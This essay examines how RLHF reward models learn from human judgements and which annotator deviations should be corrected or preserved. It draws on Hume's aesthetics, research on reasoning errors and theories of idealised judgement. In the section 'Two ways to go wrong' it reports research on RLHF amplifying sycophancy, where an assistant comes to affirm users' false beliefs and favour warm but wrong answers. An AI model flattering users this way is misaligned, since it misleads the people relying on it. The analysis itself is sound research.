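# Which deviations in human feedback a reward model should correct, and which it should preserve

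## What a reward model learns from human judgements, and what counts as a deviation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of which output is better. Developers use it when nobody can write down in advance what makes an output good, such as what makes one explanation clearer than another or one reply to an upset person kinder. Annotators, usually paid workers, supply the judgements. Developers use these to train a reward model, which scores outputs, and then use the scores to train the system that the public uses. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one part of post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

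Judgements vary between annotators, and the same annotator's judgements can vary over a day. Some of this variation comes from tiredness, haste or ignorance, and some comes from taste and moral outlook. A developer usually wants the reward model to learn only from the second kind, but can't tell from a recorded choice alone which kind influenced it.

### From comparisons to a trained model

A reward model learns from comparisons, in which an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. In an example from Lambert's *Lecture 2*, the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One response explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, while the other vaguely mentions light, the atmosphere "and stuff". The annotator picks the first. In many interfaces, the annotator also rates how much better it is on a five- or eight-point scale,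 but developers commonly reduce the answer to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. The chosen response need not be correct, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*. It only has to be judged better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

Next comes the reward model. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that puts out a single number, the score r, in place of the next word. For each comparison, training adjusts the model to reduce the quantity

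loss = −log(logistic(r(chosen) − r(rejected))),

where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the chosen response already scores one point higher, the loss is 0.31. If the two scores are equal it is 0.69, and if the chosen response scores one point lower it is 1.31. Each comparison therefore pushes the two scores apart in the annotator's direction, and the push is strongest where the model had them the wrong way round. Only differences count: adding ten points to every score would change nothing.

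In the last step the assistant itself changes. It writes responses to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The goal is to maximise

average reward − λ · KL(new model, starting model),

where KL measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and λ is the price of moving. Without that penalty, language models often end up producing nonsense that happens to score well, as Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) report in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The standard recipe at the time of ChatGPT used about 100,000 prompts for the comparisons and another 100,000 for this last step. Developers often repeat the cycle with new comparisons. Within a cycle, though, no annotator takes part in the last step,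 and whatever the reward model has misunderstood about the annotators goes into the assistant unchecked.

### The standard choice model

The loss above rests on an assumption about how people choose:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B))).

The higher A scores relative to B, the more often people choose it. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably they do so. If A scores one point higher than B, the probability of choosing A is about 0.62 at β = 0.5, 0.73 at β = 1, and 0.88 at β = 2. At β = 0 the annotator chooses at random, and at large β the annotator chooses the higher-scored option almost every time. With β set to 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which most reward models still use.

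*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the psychological model behind the formula. Each option has a hidden utility. The annotator perceives that utility with random noise added and picks whichever option looks better at that moment. If the noise has a Gumbel distribution, which is a bell-like curve, the formula follows exactly. Lambert calls it a useful approximation and "not a law of nature".

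Everything that might lead an annotator to pick the lower-scored option has to fit into that disturbance. At β = 1 and a difference of one point, the formula predicts that annotators will choose the lower-scored option, B, 27 times in 100. It doesn't represent their reasons, and it uses the same β however careful the annotator is, however long they have been working, and whatever the question is about. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) objects that the usual practice treats systematic bias as uniform random noise, and proposes changing β from one comparison to the next. Casper and colleagues object that disagreement between people is also treated as noise, so that where preferences differ "the majority wins".

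Kaufmann and colleagues collect figures from early work on language models, in which two annotators, or two researchers, agreed on only roughly 73% of comparisons. The choice model reproduces that figure if each annotator independently picks the higher-scored response with probability 84%. But two people would also agree 73% of the time, on average, in a population where 84% always prefer one kind of response and 16% always prefer the other. The fitted scores are the same in both cases, with a gap of about 1.7 points at β = 1, even though the first population shares one noisy preference and the second is split between two consistent ones.

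Random noise averages out as the data grow, but it is less certain that real deviations do. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) consider annotators whose judgement shifts under strain. These shifts will average out if they are independent and centred on a stable preference, but if strain tends to push choices the same way, more labels only make the wrong estimate more precise. Suppose rested annotators choose a certain response 70% of the time, tired ones choose it 40% of the time, and half the labels come from tired people. The data then converge on 55%, and the score gap is 0.20 instead of the 0.85 that rested annotators alone would produce, however many labels the developer buys. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this mechanism as a hypothesis to test, and most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from content moderators who read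 disturbing material, not from people who rank chatbot answers.

### Deviation from what?

A judgement is a deviation only relative to some reference point, and people who use the word often don't say which one they mean. Four reference points matter here.

A judgement can deviate from a fact, as when an annotator marks a false date as accurate. It can also deviate from a rule of rationality, such as a law of logic or probability. Dunwoody (2009) recounts in *Introduction to the special issue* that the psychologist Kenneth Hammond distinguished "correspondence" criteria, which concern whether a judgement is accurate about the world, from "coherence" criteria, which concern whether it follows logic or some other formal model. A judgement can meet either kind of criterion and fail the other. For example, someone's beliefs about a war may be consistent with each other but all false.

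The third reference point is other evaluators, and the fourth is the same evaluator at another time. *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, a 2026 study of people learning to spot techniques of social influence in texts, uses both. It compares annotators with one another, and it compares the labels each annotator gave the same texts before and after the main work. A change over time need not be a mistake, since the annotator may have learned something, but it may also happen for no good reason. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert notes that preferences can drift while a person labels many examples in a row, even though the training treats the labels as independent.

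A judgement can deviate from one of these standards and agree with another. The best-known case is the Linda problem, which Horter and colleagues use as their opening example. People read that Linda is outspoken, studied philosophy and cared about social justice as a student. They then say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, which cannot be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Their answer breaks a rule of probability but agrees with the majority. If one annotator with statistical training picks the first, a developer who judges labels by agreement between annotators would throw out the only correct label because it deviates from the majority.

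### The late-shift annotator

Suppose a student, nervous about an exam the next morning, asks an assistant when the First World War ended, and the assistant produces two answers. The short one says that the fighting ended with the armistice of 11 November 1918. The long one reassures the student, gives the same date, describes the last months of the war, and wrongly adds that the Treaty of Versailles, which was signed in 1919, followed later that year. An annotator in the last hour of a shift marks the long answer as better.

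At least five things might explain the choice, and each suggests a different way of changing it.

| Possible explanation | What would probably change the choice |
|---|---|
| Fatigue: the annotator skimmed and took length for care | A night's sleep |
| Ignorance: the annotator did not know the treaty's date | Learning the date |
| Order: the long answer came first on the screen | Swapping the two answers |
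| A taste for fullness | Little; the same annotator likes full answers in the morning too |
| A belief that kindness to a frightened student matters more than a side remark about a treaty | Perhaps an argument, or a student who is not frightened |

Fatigue or order would make this an accidental deviation, one due to the circumstances of judging. The taste or the belief would make it a characteristic deviation, one that comes from the annotator's lasting character, values or way of thinking. Ignorance doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it outlasts the shift but the annotator would presumably be glad to lose it. More than one of the five causes can apply at once, since a person who cares about kindness can also be tired.

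The four reference points do not settle the matter either. The choice deviates from a fact if the annotator was asked which answer is more accurate, but if they were asked which is better, the facts about 1919 are not enough to decide it. The choice breaks a rule of rationality only if the annotator would reverse it when the answers swap places. Other annotators might well agree with it. The annotator was not asked at nine in the morning, so we don't know what they would have said then.

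All five explanations are plausible. Casper and colleagues list waning attention and time pressure among the ordinary causes of bad labels, and note that paying annotators per example encourages them to cut corners. Kaufmann and colleagues cite work in which people favoured assertive answers over factual ones, because facts are hard to check without outside help. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that a score combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste into one number, together with the annotator's psychology and the influence of how the comparison was framed. The data seldom help to separate these factors. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, an RLHF dataset typically contains the prompt, the responses and the label, often a time stamp, and only sometimes the annotator's identity. Time on task, breaks and workload are usually missing.

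### Two ways to go wrong

The developer can let the late-shift label count in full, or can discount it. Either may be a mistake.

If the cause was fatigue or ignorance, keeping the label preserves an error, and the next stage of training will exploit it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study this mechanism for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to affirm what a user believes even when it is false. They prove that training against a reward makes a behaviour more frequent exactly when the behaviour is correlated with high reward among the starting model's own responses, with extra weight on the highest scores. The result holds for any behaviour, including the answers to the student's question. Suppose that 20% of the starting model's answers to such questions are warm and slightly wrong, that the rest are short and right, and that the reward model scores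 every warm answer one point higher. With λ = 1, the model that best meets the training goal gives the warm, wrong answer 40% of the time. With λ = 1/3, a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model, it does so 83% of the time, so a modest lean in the labels has become its normal behaviour. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps in favour of agreement were common and caused drift in every configuration they tried.

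The reward model can also exaggerate a tendency in human judgements before that training begins. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared human choices with those of trained preference models on surface features such as verbosity. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with the models' choices and at −0.12 with the human ones. It is disputed whether a preference for length is a bias, but here the models' choices favoured such features far more than the human choices did.

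If the cause was the belief about kindness, discounting the label treats a value as an error and removes it. By the same arithmetic in reverse, if the correction leaves warm answers one point below short ones, their share falls from 20% to about 1% at λ = 1/3. Values that only a minority of annotators hold are especially at risk. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that smoothing disagreement away as noise silences minority perspectives, above all on subjective questions such as what counts as toxic. It says the usual measures of agreement encourage this, because the surest way to raise them is to remove whoever disagrees.

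*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) gives some idea of what is lost when disagreement is discarded. It compared five ways of handling disagreement in the ratings that train a model. Keeping every rating lowered the toxicity score of the model's output by 0.242, averaging the ratings lowered it by 0.229, majority vote by 0.158, and keeping only the items on which everyone agreed by 0.039. This is decent evidence that the discarded ratings carried information. It is weaker evidence about values, because requiring full consensus also leaves much less data to train on, and because averaging, which blends the minority's view into a single figure, did almost as well as keeping every rating.

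An erased value is also the harder of the two mistakes to notice. Annotators who see the assistant give wrong dates in a soothing tone can mark those answers down in the next round. But they can only choose between the answers they are shown, so they can't express a preference for warm answers once the assistant stops writing them. Casper and colleagues warn that errors in a reward model become difficult to correct through feedback once the assistant stops producing varied alternatives.

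## Defects of judgement and blameless differences

David Hume's 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste* is the classic attempt to tell faulty judgements of literature from merely different ones. It begins with two common beliefs that seem to contradict each other. One is that nobody can be wrong about taste, because beauty "exists merely in the mind" of the person who enjoys it. The other is that some tastes are plainly worse than others. Hume thinks that ranking the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton would be as absurd as calling a molehill as high as Tenerife.

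Hume's solution is to ask what caused a judgement. Some readers fail to enjoy a good poem because of obstacles such as haste, prejudice or inexperience. Others prefer a different poem because of their temperament. Hume thinks we may correct a judgement that comes from haste, but have no grounds for correcting one that comes from temperament.

### The sound organ and the sick one

Hume compares taste in literature to the bodily senses. Someone with a fever doesn't insist on their own judgement of flavours, and someone with jaundice, which was thought to make everything look yellow, doesn't pronounce on colours. Hume held that colour, like beauty, exists only in the perceiver, but we still call the colour that a healthy eye sees in daylight the true one. A standard of correctness can therefore rest on what people perceive when the relevant organ is sound, provided that they mostly agree, and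 doesn't require a fact about the object alone.

A good judge can also judge badly for a short time. Hume says that readers who want to test a poem should choose the time and place with care and bring a calm mind and full attention, or else "our experiment will be fallacious". He distrusts first readings because of their "flutter or hurry of thought". If fatigue explains why the late-shift annotator preferred the long answer about the armistice, Hume would call that label a failed experiment.

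Other defects last longer. The main one is a lack of what Hume calls delicacy, the ability to notice every ingredient even when it is faint and mixed with others. He illustrates it with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two kinsmen of Sancho Panza taste wine from a barrel. Both call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. The two men would have had delicacy even if nobody had emptied the barrel, but it would have been harder to prove. Each disagreed with the crowd and with the other taster, but both had noticed something that was in the wine.

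Delicacy is one of five marks of what Hume calls a true judge. The others are practice with the kind of work being judged, comparison with many other works, freedom from prejudice, and good sense. A judge needs good sense to see how the parts of a work fit together and whether they serve its purpose, which is to persuade in a speech and to instruct in a history. Few people have all five, and the joint verdict of those who do is Hume's standard of taste.

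### Ovid at twenty, Tacitus at fifty

Hume then names two sources of disagreement that practice and good sense cannot remove. The first is personal temper. At twenty a reader may prefer Ovid, who wrote about love affairs, at forty the reflective Horace, and at fifty perhaps the historian Tacitus. Hume says we choose a favourite author as we choose a friend, because we find someone like ourselves. The second source is the manners and opinions of one's own time and country, which make familiar scenes more moving than foreign ones. Where such differences are blameless on both sides, Hume says "we seek in vain for a standard" to settle them.

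Hume counts a liking for concise, energetic writing and a liking for copious, rich and harmonious writing among the blameless tastes. Critics go wrong only if they approve of one style and condemn all the rest. So Hume would correct the late-shift annotator's label if the annotator merely skimmed, but not if it reflects a lasting taste for fuller writing, even though the recorded choice is the same in both cases.

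Hume also limits how much temperament can excuse. It affects how much we praise a work, but it does not "confound all the boundaries of beauty and deformity". A reader's age may reasonably determine whether they prefer Ovid or Horace, but not whether they prefer Milton or Ogilby.

It is less clear what Hume's standard looks like once it allows for these differences. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* (2024) argues that the true judges' joint verdict is the standard because it takes in their blameless differences. On that reading, the standard is closer to a range of sound opinions than to one ranking. Hume's remarks about Ovid and Horace fit this reading well, but his appeal to "an entire or a considerable uniformity of sentiment" among healthy judges fits it less well, so the text does not settle the matter.

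### The argument step by step

Hume never sets the argument out as a list, but it can take this form:

1. Beauty is a feeling that a work causes in a mind.
2. Human minds are alike enough that certain qualities naturally please and others displease.
3. The qualities have this effect only when the mind is sound and the conditions are favourable.
4. So when a quality that normally pleases fails to please someone, the usual cause is a defect or a hindrance.
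5. We can detect defects without first deciding whether the person's verdict is right.
6. So the verdicts of people without defects have authority over other verdicts.
7. Where two people without defects still disagree, nothing ranks one verdict above the other.

The argument depends heavily on step 2. Hume's evidence is that Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome two thousand years ago and still pleases them in Paris and London. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, finds this evidence too narrow, since Hume's examples of excellence come almost entirely from the Western classical tradition. Lasting admiration is also less continuous than the case of Homer suggests. The painter Caravaggio fell out of favour in the mid-seventeenth century and did not recover until the early twentieth. Hume had written in his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* that things can please us "by custom, or by caprice"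 as well as through our natural constitution.

To repair the argument, Windsor proposes a weaker premise, that separate artistic "worlds" each have their own shared sentiments and good critics. The argument still works, but a judge then has authority only within one world. An expert on baroque painting would have the authority to correct a careless viewer of Caravaggio, but not a lover of cubism.

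Step 4 has a different weakness. If every failure to enjoy Homer counts as a sign of defective judgement, nobody can offer evidence against Homer, because not enjoying him is enough to disqualify a critic. Only step 5 protects against this, by requiring a way to find defects that doesn't start from the critic's opinion of the work.

### Recognising a good judge

Critics of Hume have long said that he has no such way. Windsor quotes the philosopher Peter Kivy's version of the charge, in which good works are those that good critics approve, good critics are those with the five marks, and critics with the five marks are those who approve good works.

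Hume anticipated this problem. He asks where we can find such critics and how we can tell them from pretenders, and he answers that "these are questions of fact, not of sentiment". People may argue at length over whether a certain critic is prejudiced, but they do so by producing evidence, as they would about any other fact.

The reply works well for four of the marks. We can find out how many plays a critic has seen, and whether the critic has compared good ones with bad ones, is related to the playwright, and reasons soundly about other things. Delicacy is harder to check. The key at the bottom of the barrel proved that there was iron in the wine, but not that a taste of iron makes wine worse. Delicate taste, in Hume's sense, requires noticing the qualities that naturally please or displease, and it is hard to know which qualities those are without trusting somebody's taste.

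Windsor argues that Hume avoids the circularity by starting from works that have pleased people across many countries and centuries. We derive rough rules about what pleases from these works, then test individuals against the rules. Suppose two people are looking at Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus*, and one points out that a disciple's receding hand is too large. If the other accepts that bad proportions are a flaw in this kind of painting, and had missed the hand, that is some evidence that the first person has more delicate taste. The rule doesn't apply to every painting, since odd proportions wouldn't be a flaw in a cubist one.

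This breaks the circle because the works are first identified by general admiration, not by a panel of experts. It works poorly for chatbot answers, which readers haven't had centuries to judge. A developer can do the equivalent of emptying the barrel by checking whether the annotator noticed the wrong date for the Treaty of Versailles, but that check can't show how much a wrong date should count against an answer that calms a frightened student.

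Kivy also worried that saying a critic has good sense already praises the critic. Even if we can establish as a fact who has the five marks, someone must still judge that these are the right marks. Hume answers that everybody values them. Windsor doubts that everybody does, or should, in every case. Some dance music may be best appreciated by people too intoxicated to have much sense, and the art critic Clement Greenberg declined to study a painting at length before judging it. If Windsor is right, the qualities a good judge needs depend partly on what the person is judging.

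### Foreign manners and foreign vice

Hume thinks modern readers should make the effort to accept the customs of other ages, such as those in epics where princesses carry water from the spring and kings prepare their own food. He thinks anyone shocked by such scenes shows "false delicacy". But when a poet describes vicious conduct without any sign of blame, Hume counts it as a flaw in the poem: "I cannot, nor is it proper I should, enter into such sentiments". Even Homer loses merit this way, because his heroes lack humanity.

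The exception seems to clash with freedom from prejudice, since Hume had said that a critic must adopt the point of view of the work's intended audience, and Homer's audience admired those heroes. *Good Sense, Art, and Morality in Hume's 'Of the Standard of Taste'* (Winegar, 2011) considers several ways to resolve the clash. Michelle Mason had suggested that judges who can adapt to strange customs have already shown enough imagination, so we shouldn't call them prejudiced for refusing to adapt to cruelty. Winegar replies that one could still conclude that only ancient Greeks can properly judge the *Iliad*. Winegar's own solution relies on good sense. For Hume, prejudice means judging obstinately or rashly. Dismissing a play because a king cooks his dinner is rash because no standard forbids it, but we do have a standard against cruelty, so condemning it isn't rash.

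That makes Hume consistent, but he has to assume that the reader's moral standard is right, and he says little to support this. He observes that "long custom" has made our moral sentiments familiar, and that people who are confident in their standard rightly refuse to suspend it. But Homer's listeners were also used to their moral standard and confident in it. Closer to his own time, Hume condemns two French tragedies, *Polyeucte* and *Athalie*, for religious bigotry, while reporting that Paris audiences applauded the sentiments he objects to.

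This line is no easier to draw between annotators. Suppose a young woman tells an assistant that her father dislikes her fiancé. One reply advises her to trust her own judgement, and another to seek her father's blessing first. Annotators in two countries may prefer different replies. Hume would excuse a difference in manners but not one in morals, and he gives whoever must decide which it is no guide except their own moral habits.

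### Habit and upbringing

Habit causes a wider problem for Hume because it appears on both sides of his distinction between defects of judgement and blameless differences. Practice is a habit that makes judges better. Prejudice is often a habit too, as in the critic who is "full of the manners of his own age and country" and rashly condemns everything else. Yet a mild preference for the scenes and characters of one's own country also comes from habit, and Hume considers it blameless. In "The Sceptic", which Winegar discusses, Hume grants that education has "prodigious effects" on the mind, but says that only long and repeated habit can really alter someone's moral sentiments. Upbringing is therefore an accident of birth that becomes as fixed as any other part of a person's character.

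Upbringing also determines who can become a true judge. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Reading David Hume's "Of the Standard of Taste"* reports an objection by the philosopher Carolyn Korsmeyer, who argues that women in Hume's day could not have met his conditions, because society excluded them from public affairs and an education in modesty denied them the breadth of experience that good taste requires. The reviewer answers that we can keep the theory and note that more people now qualify as judges. That is a fair defence, but anyone applying the theory in 1757 would have correctly found that women lacked practice, and would have discounted their verdicts because of how society had treated them.

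How a disposition began is therefore a poor guide to whether it belongs to the person now, and what sustains the judgement is a better one. A deviation is accidental if it would disappear when the same person, with the same character, values and ways of thinking, judged in different circumstances, such as after a night's sleep, with more time, or with the options in the other order. It is characteristic if it would remain because those lasting traits produce it. Under these definitions, a taste learned in childhood is characteristic even if luck shaped that childhood, but ignorance still fits neither definition.

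A belief formed in a single session can also outlast the evidence for it. *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (Stich, 1985) describes experiments in which people tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and were given invented scores. The experimenters later explained that the scores were false and even showed participants the sheet that had assigned them to succeed or fail. People assigned to succeed still rated their own ability much higher than people assigned to fail did. Persistence alone is therefore not enough to make a deviation characteristic of a person. The belief must also have become part of how the person values or thinks, and a mistaken estimate of one's skill at judging suicide notes hardly qualifies.

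### Lapses and competence

Researchers who study reasoning have borrowed a similar distinction from linguistics, between competence and performance. A tired person who knows English well may still garble a sentence. Their knowledge of the grammar is their competence, and the garbled sentence is a performance error. If bad reasoning consists of performance errors, then people know the right rules but sometimes fail to apply them.

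The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen defended a strong version of this view in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (Cohen, 2008, a reprint of the 1981 article). He points to a "web of paradox" in which psychologists report serious and systematic errors among students who go on to run the sophisticated institutions of modern civilisation. He argues that rules of reasoning are authoritative because they fit people's intuitions about which inferences are sound, and that a theory of human competence has to predict the same intuitions. He concludes that human competence can't diverge from the correct rules, so experiments can reveal only lapses, illusions, or mistakes by the experimenters.

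*Reason and Rationality* sets out the opposing view, that ordinary people lack the competence for many reasoning tasks and rely instead on simple rules of thumb that lead to errors. Stich defends the psychologists and gives examples that are hard to explain as lapses. In one, each of four cards has a shape on the left half, the right half or both, and one half of each card is covered. Participants say which covered halves they must see to learn whether every card with a circle on the left also has one on the right. The answer is the card showing a circle on the left and the card showing no circle on the right. Only 5 of 128 university students chose correctly. When experimenters had participants uncover the card they had ignored, and it broke the rule, many agreed that the rule was false but still insisted that they had not needed to see that card.

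A tired speaker who garbles a sentence will usually correct it on hearing it played back, but these participants did not correct themselves. Yet in a version about sealed envelopes and postage stamps, 22 of 24 people answered correctly. People can evidently follow the logic in a familiar setting, so neither side's simplest explanation fits both results.

The usual wrong answer to the Linda problem, known as the conjunction fallacy, is a similar case. Defenders of ordinary reasoning reply that people take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, and so sensibly answer a different question. Such misreading explains only part of the effect. When Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who devised the problem, changed the option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", the share of people committing the fallacy fell from 85% to 57%,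 which is still a majority.

Reasoning errors also cluster in the same people. If they were random lapses, a person who made one would be no more likely than anyone else to make another. Students who avoid the conjunction fallacy tend to score higher on academic aptitude tests, which suggests that they have understood something the others missed. Hume similarly proposed identifying good judges by independent evidence before looking at their verdicts.

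But the method doesn't always support the textbook answer. In another problem, 85% of a city's taxis are green and 15% are blue, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the taxi in an accident was blue. The textbook answer, from probability theory, is a 41% chance that it was blue. Students who trusted the witness and answered above 70% had higher aptitude scores than those who answered near 41%. Either the textbook standard doesn't suit that problem, or aptitude is an imperfect guide to who is right. The evidence on the conjunction fallacy is better, and it supports the view, against Cohen, that a stable way of thinking can be wrong.

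### Why the distinction does not settle what to correct

Hume's examples make it tempting to correct every accidental deviation and preserve every characteristic one. Both rules have exceptions.

| | Worth correcting | Worth preserving |
|---|---|---|
| **Accidental** | A tired annotator skims two answers and takes length for care | An annotator who buried a parent last week sees that a polished condolence note would hurt |
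| **Characteristic** | An annotator regularly rates a detailed story as more probable than one part of it | An annotator likes concise writing, or copious writing |

The conjunction fallacy, which is judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone, is a defect that a reward model should correct. It is widespread and persists even when people are well rested, but a reward model that learned it would score forecasts higher for added detail that makes them less likely to come true.

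The bereaved annotator is the less familiar exception. Suppose one condolence note says gracefully that time heals, and another is clumsy but mentions the dead man by name and offers to bring dinner on Thursday. The annotator would normally pick the graceful note, and may do so again in a few years, but picks the clumsy one in the week after the funeral. This preference is accidental because it depends on a passing circumstance. It may also be the better judgement, because the annotator now knows how such notes feel to the person who receives them. That knowledge would also count in the judgement's favour under full-information theories, which take as their standard what people would judge if they knew everything relevant.

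Hume's conditions for a good judge conflict when an annotator is grieving. The annotator has gained practice and delicacy, and can probably point out a hurtful phrase so that others notice it too. But the annotator has lost the calm that Hume also requires, and grief may distort other verdicts, such as by making a cheerful birthday message seem heartless. If a developer discarded everything the annotator marked that week to remove the bad judgements about birthday messages, the good judgements about condolences would be lost too.

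## Idealised judgement as the standard of correction

The bereaved annotator's choice of the clumsy condolence note seemed right because the annotator had learned how it feels to receive such notes. That suggests a test that applies to accidental and characteristic deviations alike. On this proposal, a judgement is an error if the person would drop it under better conditions, such as full information and calm reflection. Their idealised judgement is the one they would make under those conditions.

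The test works well for ignorance, which is neither accidental nor characteristic. If the late-shift annotator would rate the long answer lower after learning when the Treaty of Versailles was signed, the label was an error, no matter how long the annotator had not known the date. The only authority here is a better-informed version of the same person, whereas Hume appealed to the verdict of better judges.

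A harder case involves religion. A man tells an assistant that he no longer believes in God and asks whether to take communion at his sister's Catholic wedding to keep the peace. The assistant tells him to go ahead because it will please his family and harm nobody. A devout Catholic annotator scores this answer 2 out of 10. She believes that Christ is present in the bread and that receiving it without faith is a grave wrong. She is rested, has read the answer carefully and would give it the same score tomorrow. But suppose that if she learned much more about the history of her church, about other religions and about her own reasons for believing, she would lose her faith and give the answer an 8.

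### What the better conditions are

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), starts from considered judgements, which people make when they have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide correctly. He excludes judgements that people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. Considered judgements can still be wrong, so Rawls has people look for principles that fit them. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, people revise one or the other, and they keep revising until the two agree. Rawls calls this state reflective equilibrium. A more demanding version also has people weigh rival principles and the arguments for them, and they may change their minds radically. Rawls was writing about justice, so applying his method to chatbot answers is an extension.

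Other philosophers have held that what is good for a person depends on what that person would want if fully informed. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, counts Richard Brandt, John Harsanyi and Peter Railton among them, though they set different conditions for idealisation.

Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) describes a procedure called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant available information to mind at the right moments, without the influence of rewards, loaded language or anyone's prestige. The rational desires are those that would survive this process. Harsanyi, in a 1982 essay, distinguishes the preferences people show from their true preferences, which are those they would have if they had all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind best suited to rational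 choice. When adding up preferences across society, Harsanyi also leaves out those that come from malice, envy or sadism.

Railton's 1986 version takes the form of advice. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, quotes the condition, which is what a person would want himself to want if he were "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and made no errors of reasoning about facts or means. The informed self says what he would want in his actual, less informed situation, rather than what would suit someone so well informed.

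The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted instead to decide what a superintelligent AI should aim for. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's "volition" is for box B, even though he decided on A. Yudkowsky's AI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured together for longer. It would count only the desires that people would want it to count, and would act only where the resulting wishes largely agree. A strong and consistent wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%, so agreement doesn't simply mean a majority.

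| Theory | What it corrects | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Rawls, considered judgements | Judgements made in doubt, in distress or for gain | Calm, confident judgements, even ill-informed ones |
| Rawls, reflective equilibrium | Judgements that conflict with principles the person keeps on reflection | Judgements that fit those principles |
| Brandt | Desires that fade when the person dwells on the facts | Desires that survive, however they began |
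| Harsanyi | Preferences due to missing facts, careless reasoning or a poor state of mind | Differences of taste between informed, careful people |
| Railton | Wants that the informed self would advise against | Wants that suit the person's actual situation |
| Yudkowsky | Wishes that people would disown if they knew more and became who they wish to be | Matters on which extrapolated wishes conflict or can't be predicted |

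### Whether the low rating is an error

The annotator's rating of 2 easily qualifies as a considered judgement, because she is calm, sure of it, and has nothing to gain from it. It also fits her principles, one of which is presumably that nobody should treat a sacred rite as a social courtesy. The rating could be an error only under the more demanding form of reflective equilibrium, and only if she found the arguments against her religion more convincing than the convictions they challenge.

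On Brandt's theory, the rating is an error if her aversion to communion without belief would fade as she dwelt on the facts, even if it faded for a bad reason. For example, vivid accounts of crimes by priests might destroy her reverence for the sacrament, though they are poor evidence about whether God exists. Conversely, if she stopped believing but a revulsion learned in childhood would not go away, Brandt would count the revulsion as rational.

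Harsanyi's requirement of careful reasoning rules out the first of these results. A careful reasoner wouldn't give up a doctrine about bread because some priests were criminals, so the rating is an error only if the facts count against her faith. If Catholic teaching is true, she would still give the 2 with full information. A developer who wanted to apply Harsanyi's test would therefore first have to decide whether Catholic teaching is true.

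Railton's theory may justify preserving the rating even if the annotator would be an atheist if she were informed. Her informed self would know that her marriage, friendships and sense of purpose all depend on the church, and might want her to keep caring about the sacrament. But theories of a person's own good are an awkward fit here, because the annotator is judging what an assistant should tell a stranger, not what would benefit her. A belief that is good for her to hold could still lead her to give him bad advice.

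For Yudkowsky, the answer depends on what kind of person the annotator wants to be. In one of his examples, Fred says he wants to kill Steve to protect others, but he actually hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. If the annotator similarly hopes to follow the evidence wherever it leads, her extrapolated volition would exclude the rating. If she hopes above all to stay faithful through doubt, and wouldn't want anyone to extrapolate her faith away, the same method gives a reason to keep the rating.

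### The argument for idealising

The case for using idealised judgement as the standard can be set out as follows:

1. People sometimes judge one thing better than another because of a false belief, a lapse in reasoning or a disturbed state of mind.
2. When they discover this, they usually disown the judgement.
3. So what a person judges at a given moment can differ from what they value.
4. On questions of value, no standard independent of people's attitudes settles who is right.
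5. So the standard for correcting a person's judgement is what that same person would judge without those faults.
6. The person without the faults has authority over the person who has them.
7. There is one definite judgement that the person without the faults would make.
8. So a judgement is an error if the person would drop it under the better conditions.

The Catholic annotator would reject premise 4, since she thinks communion is sacred whatever anyone feels about it. Philosophers who accept that premise have objected to the later steps.

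### Why idealise at all?

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) challenges the move to premise 5. Checking the batteries in a watch makes sense because the correct time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery could never make it wrong. Enoch argues that subjectivists, who think people's attitudes determine what is valuable, are in a similar position. If there is no independent truth about value, improved attitudes can't track it more accurately, so subjectivists should accept the attitudes people already have. They refuse because this has absurd implications, for example that petrol is good for someone who mistakes it for gin. Enoch considers it ad hoc to idealise merely to escape such results.

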